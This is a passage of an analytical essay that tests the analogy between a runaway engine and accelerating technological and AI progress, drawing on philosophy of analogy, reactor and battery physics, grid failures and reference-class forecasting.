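In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a way to test arguments from analogy. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, explains it with her simplest example, the question of whether people live on the Moon. The Earth and the Moon are both spheres, but the Earth has air and people, while the Moon has no air. Hesse would list these features in two columns and ask which features cause which. Air helps make a place habitable and a spherical shape doesn't, so the missing air matters far more than the shared shape.

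Hesse set three requirements. The two cases must share observable features, those features must be causally connected with the outcome in the first case, and the second case must not lack anything essential to that connection. Bartha later reduced these to two. The shared features must have a clear connection to the outcome in the first case, and there must be no known difference that would prevent the same connection in the second.

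The engine easily meets the first of Bartha's conditions, because speed raises the stress in a rim until the metal breaks. Technology would meet the second only if it had counterparts to both the stress and the metal's strength.

An engine with drag and a technology on an S-curve can follow the same equation even if only the engine has a speed at which it bursts, so the shared equation doesn't show that the technology must break down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives a similar example. "Has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules for swans as "has the same length as" does for lines, but swans gathering in groups is no reason to think that equal lines do.

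Some similarities count against the conclusion of an analogy. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which might suggest that there is life on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes life harder, so this similarity weakens the case for life on Mars today. Likewise, if technology has its own friction, as an engine does, that is a reason to expect technology to level off rather than break down.

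The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones. *The Material Theory of Induction*, his book on scientific reasoning, describes how physicists inferred that light must travel through a medium, because sound and water waves do, and that heat is a conserved substance, because it flows like a fluid. Both inferences were reasonable until new evidence showed they were wrong. In Norton's view, facts about the particular case have to justify the inference. Looking for actual strains in society would therefore be more useful than refining the comparison with engines.

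The engine comparison could also make an idea worth investigating, even if it doesn't make the idea probable.

### The parts of an engine and their counterparts

| Engine | Nearest counterpart in technology | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The level of technology, or its pace of change | Doubtful | One can rise while the other falls |
| Fuel | Chips, electricity, data, money and researchers | Supported | Progress slows when they run short |
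| Load | Work for customers, which competes with research | Doubtful | Customers also pay for the research |
| Friction | Ideas that become harder to find, and slow experiments | Supported | Research productivity has fallen |
| Stress | Overused resources, complexity and dangerous inventions | Doubtful | The strains are real, but no known law links them to speed |
| Governor | Prices, regulation and voluntary pauses | Doubtful | They often act late, and some ignore danger |
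| Bursting point | A pace or level at which society stops working | Missing | Nobody has measured one |

An engine's load is a poor match for an AI company's customers, because an engine that loses its load keeps its fuel supply. A company can move chips from serving customers to doing research, which resembles disconnecting the load. But the customers' payments help to buy the chips, so a company that stopped serving them would soon run short of money.

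A more serious problem is that an engine's speed has no single counterpart in technology. In an engine, the feedback and the stress both depend on speed. In technology, the feedback depends mainly on the level technology has reached, because better tools make research more productive. But when people say that technology is moving too fast for society, they mean its pace of change.

Suppose technology follows the equation used earlier for an engine with drag, so that at level w it gains 0.5w − 0.001w² a year. The pace of change peaks at 62.5 units a year, when the level is 250, so a society that could withstand 70 units a year would never break down. The pace then falls towards zero as the level approaches 500, and society has almost nothing new to adapt to. An engine's rim, by contrast, bears the most stress when its speed has levelled off at 500.

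Some dangers, such as those from existing nuclear weapons, depend on the level of technology. Anyone who uses the engine comparison therefore has to say whether each danger comes from that level or from the pace of change.

The comparison lacks a known bursting point for societies because they are much harder to test than rotors. Engineers can spin a rotor until it breaks and then build another. Historians can study societies that collapsed, but their technologies were different and changed much more slowly than ours.

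### The strongest similarities

The best-supported similarity is self-feeding growth, which can occur both in a turbocharged engine running on vapour and in AI research. This is a reason to expect fast progress, but feedback damages an engine only by raising its speed. We would also have to know that fast progress strains something essential before expecting damage from technology.

Engines and technology also depend on outside inputs. A runaway diesel stops soon after someone cuts off its air. AI development needs electricity and advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, has supplied the machines that print the most advanced chips. This suggests that people or shortages could stop AI development, but not that it must end in destruction, since an engine can run out of fuel without bursting.

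An engine soon stops without air, but shortages can end the growth of technology and leave earlier progress intact. If chip production stopped, the chips already in data centres would work for years, and researchers would still know what they had learned.

The similarity most relevant to destruction is that one weak part can bring down the whole. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch because a rubber seal in one of its boosters had stiffened in the cold. Almost every other part had worked, but all seven astronauts died. Similarly, one badly guarded laboratory could cause a catastrophe even in a country with excellent hospitals and a reliable power grid.

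Progress can increase this danger by adding parts faster than people can check them. If each essential part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal flaw, a system with 1,000 such parts has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a system with 10,000 has about a 63% chance. This assumes that the system cannot survive the loss of even one part, which is less often true of a society than of a spacecraft.

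### Redesigning technology while it runs

Nobody can strengthen a flywheel while it is turning, but people change technology all the time, so a strain that would break this year's technology may be harmless to next year's. For example, when rising clock speeds threatened to overheat processors, engineers put more cores on each chip instead.

A defender of the comparison can reply that redesign may be too slow. The stress in a rim rises with the square of its speed, so if the speed doubles every year, the rim's strength must quadruple every year to keep pace. If the rim starts at a quarter of its breaking stress and engineers double its strength each year, it will reach half its breaking stress after one year and break after two, even though it will be four times as strong as at the start.

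Redesign can also add weaknesses. Making an AI model more capable may give it abilities that its safeguards were not built to handle, and competition encourages companies to spend more on capability than on safeguards.

This is a serious reply, but it no longer depends on the engine comparison. It rests on the claim that protection improves too slowly. People could test that claim by measuring, for example, how long companies take to repair known security flaws and whether that time is getting shorter as AI improves.

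### Many machines instead of one

An engine is a single machine that one broken part can wreck, whereas technology consists of many machines, most of which people can replace. Other factories keep running when one factory's engine bursts, and Concorde's passengers took slower aircraft after it retired.

Tightly linked machines may fail together. In August 2003 several power lines in Ohio sagged into trees and shut down, while a software fault kept the alarms in a control room from sounding. As each line failed, its current moved to other lines and overloaded some of them. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

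A small difference in spare capacity can decide whether one failure spreads. Suppose ten lines share a load equally, and each can carry 100 units. If the total load is 900, each line carries 90. When one fails, the other nine carry 100 each and just hold. If the total load is 950, about 6% more, one failure raises the load on the others to about 106 each, and they all fail.

Machines can also fail together because they share a flaw. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. If thousands of organisations come to rely on the same AI model, a flaw in it could affect them all at once.

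In both cases, however, people repaired the damage. Most of those affected by the blackout had power again within two days, and nearly all the crashed computers were working within about ten days. A failure would resemble a burst engine only if it also destroyed people's ability to make repairs. A large nuclear war or an exceptionally deadly pandemic might do that, but an ordinary failure of linked computers probably would not.

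### Measuring progress

Progress has no agreed measure, unlike an engine's speed, which a driver can read from a dial. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Ord cites, argues that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. On his view, we should measure what a system can do relative to inputs such as the data and computing power it has used.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose one AI system scores 80 on a test after 100 units of training, and another scores 60 after 10 units. The second system's score is 25% lower, but its score per unit of training is 7.5 times as high. Nobody could tell from the scores alone which system represents faster progress.

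One reply is that a warning doesn't need a single measure of progress. A mechanic can tell that a bearing is overheating without knowing the engine's speed. People could likewise watch particular signs of strain, such as the number of unrepaired dangerous flaws. That would be useful, but each sign would need its own evidence that it warns of a breakdown. With an engine, we already know that a higher speed brings the rim closer to breaking, whatever the engine's other parts are doing.

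### Three runaways with different endings

Other self-feeding processes can be as dramatic as a runaway engine but end differently. When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the amplifier makes the sound louder, and the microphone picks it up again. Suppose each trip round the loop makes the signal 1.5 times as strong. If the amplifier's output starts at a thousandth of a volt and cannot exceed 30 volts, it reaches that maximum after 26 trips. With the microphone three metres from the loudspeaker, this takes about a quarter of a second.

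The amplifier then saturates because its power supply can't provide a higher voltage. The noise continues as a steady howl until somebody moves the microphone or turns down the volume. The equipment usually survives, though a loudspeaker may burn out if it can't handle the amplifier's full power. As with the engine, the outcome depends on which limit the system reaches first.

A pulsed research reactor can end its own runaway. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *Reactor Physics Pulsing* (2026) describes the steps for a TRIGA, a reactor designed to produce short, intense bursts of power:

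1. A large, sudden increase in reactivity, which measures how strongly the chain reaction tends to grow, makes the power rise very quickly.
2. The rising power heats the fuel.
3. Hotter fuel has lower reactivity, so the power stops rising and then falls.

The fuel has this effect largely because it contains hydrogen. Hot hydrogen speeds up the neutrons, which makes them less likely to split uranium.

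In a simplified model, let P be the power and T the rise in the fuel's temperature. The constant a is the initial growth rate of the power, b is how much each degree of warming reduces that rate, and c is how quickly power heats the fuel:

growth rate of power = a − bT

rate of heating = cP

The power peaks when T = a/b, because its growth rate is then zero. The fuel keeps warming as the power falls. If almost no heat escapes during the pulse, the two equations together give:

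rate of heating = aT − ½bT²

The warming therefore stops when T = 2a/b, which is twice the temperature rise at peak power. This is the same logistic equation as for the engine with drag. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.002, the numbers are also the same.

The endings differ because of the materials. *Fuel Elements for Pulsed TRIGA® Research Reactors* (Simnad, Foushee and West, 1976) reports that designers looked for a fuel that would end the surge before it damaged the core, even if all the available excess reactivity entered at once. *TRIGA® Advantages*, a page by the manufacturer, General Atomics, describes an early TRIGA that normally ran at up to 250 kilowatts but could pulse to more than 1,000 megawatts, over four thousand times as much. It returned to a safe level within milliseconds without anyone intervening. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, an automatic shutdown a few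 seconds later removes the remaining low power, but only for convenience.

This protection has a limit. In a TRIGA safety analysis from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the peak temperature rises with the reactivity added, and the safety limit is 1,100 °C. In the simplified model, if a pulse warms the fuel by 400 °C, doubling a would warm it by 800 °C, and tripling a would warm it by 1,200 °C, which is beyond the limit. A surge of power can destroy a reactor without this kind of fuel, as happened at Chernobyl in 1986, where the loss of liquid water as it boiled strengthened the chain reaction.

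A lithium-ion battery in thermal runaway also destroys itself. If a fault or outside heat makes a cell hot enough, its materials begin to react with one another. The reactions release heat, which speeds them up.

Suppose these reactions produce 1 watt of heat at 80 °C and twice as much for every further 10 °C. The surrounding air is at 25 °C and removes 0.1 watts for each degree the cell is hotter than the air. At 100 °C the cell produces 4 watts and loses 7.5, so it cools. At 120 °C it produces 16 watts and loses 9.5, so it gets hotter. The tipping point is about 111 °C. Above it, heat production soon far exceeds cooling, and the reactions continue until they have used up much of the cell's material.

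Cutting off the air does not reliably stop this, because some of the materials release oxygen as they break down. One burning cell can also heat its neighbours past their tipping points, so manufacturers put barriers between cells in large batteries.

### Choosing the reference class

A forecaster often estimates how likely something is by counting how often it happened in similar cases, called the reference class. Technological progress belongs to many reference classes, and the estimate depends on which one the forecaster uses.

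To illustrate this, we can use a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace for estimating a probability from a small number of cases:

chance of destruction = (number destroyed + 1) ÷ (number of cases + 2)

| Reference class | Cases | Destroyed | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes that engineers call runaways | Engine, battery | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| Self-feeding processes in machines | Engine, battery, microphone, TRIGA reactor | 2 of 4 | 50% |
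| Growth trends in human activity | World population, coal power, clock speeds, aircraft speeds | 0 of 4 | 17% |
| The same trends with fishing added | The four above and Newfoundland cod | 1 of 5 | 29% |

The estimate ranges from 17% to 75% depending only on which cases are included. None of these numbers is a real forecast, because the cases are few and hand-picked, and the first two rows count the engine as destroyed although some runaway engines survive. Adding one more case can change the estimate a lot, as cod does in the last row.

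We could narrow the class to systems that level off before their breaking point. None of those would break, but we could not tell whether technology belongs among them without already knowing whether it will break down.

A more useful question is which features produced each ending. The battery is a poor match for technology as a whole because it contains everything it needs for thermal runaway, whereas AI development needs a continuing supply of chips, electricity and money. But the battery may be a good match for particular inventions, such as an engineered virus that could spread from person to person without further help from the laboratory that made it.

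The TRIGA is a poor match for a different reason. Its designers chose the fuel so that heat would end the reaction before it did any damage. Technology has opposing forces too, such as the growing difficulty of research, but nobody chose them to keep society safe, so they might stop progress before it becomes dangerous or long afterwards.

The microphone is probably the closest of the three to AI development. Its feedback loop reinforces itself but depends on an outside power supply, which limits how loud it can get. If AI is like this, a shortage of computing power or electricity could make growth level off at a high plateau without a breakdown. But the amplifier's limit doesn't depend on how much noise the people in the room can bear, so we would need separate evidence of what a society could withstand at that plateau.

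The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a clearly better rival analogy can defeat an argument from analogy. The microphone shares the engine's two strongest similarities to technology, feedback and dependence on outside inputs, though it isn't clearly the better analogy in every respect. Because microphone feedback usually ends without destruction, those two similarities cannot show that technology will destroy itself.

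### Explosions, black holes and juggernauts

Other images of accelerating technology also contain assumptions. Bartha distinguishes analogies, in which the similarities are usually listed precisely, from metaphors, which are more open-ended. A metaphor is harder to check because the person using it may never say which features are supposed to carry over. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists persuasion, teaching and creative thinking among the common uses of analogy.

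Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests, without evidence, that the process would be sudden, brief and destructive. A chemical explosion ends within moments because it uses up its explosive. Good argued only that each machine could design a better one. That process might take years, and it would leave behind a more capable machine instead of wreckage.

The black hole is a poor image for accelerating technology in two ways. First, it suggests a point of no return that nobody outside can see beyond, but people live through technological change one year at a time and can observe and sometimes reverse what they have done. Second, as Brand explains, a black hole forms when a dying giant star collapses. The star collapses because it has run out of usable fuel, not because a process keeps speeding up.

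Brand admits the metaphor hides some things, including whether the change would be good for anyone. He also thinks the mere prospect of a singularity leads people to treat the next few decades as unknowable and to see haste, which they once considered a vice, as a virtue.

The sociologist Anthony Giddens compares modern society to a juggernaut, a huge force that crushes whatever is in its way. According to the University of Missouri–St. Louis' *Analyzing Modernity*, he uses the image to suggest that modern life is out of control, partly because its systems are so complex and widespread. The juggernaut endangers the people in its way, but it may never break down itself. Giddens also thinks that people keep adjusting to the problems they see and that their adjustments create new ones, which is hard to picture with a machine that only rolls forward.

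The runaway engine comparison has its own assumptions, namely that there is one machine, that a driver once controlled it, and that it will eventually stop by wrecking itself. The last assumption could affect people's decisions as much as the black hole comparison does. Someone who is confident that technology will break down before it reaches a singularity may see little reason to prepare for one.
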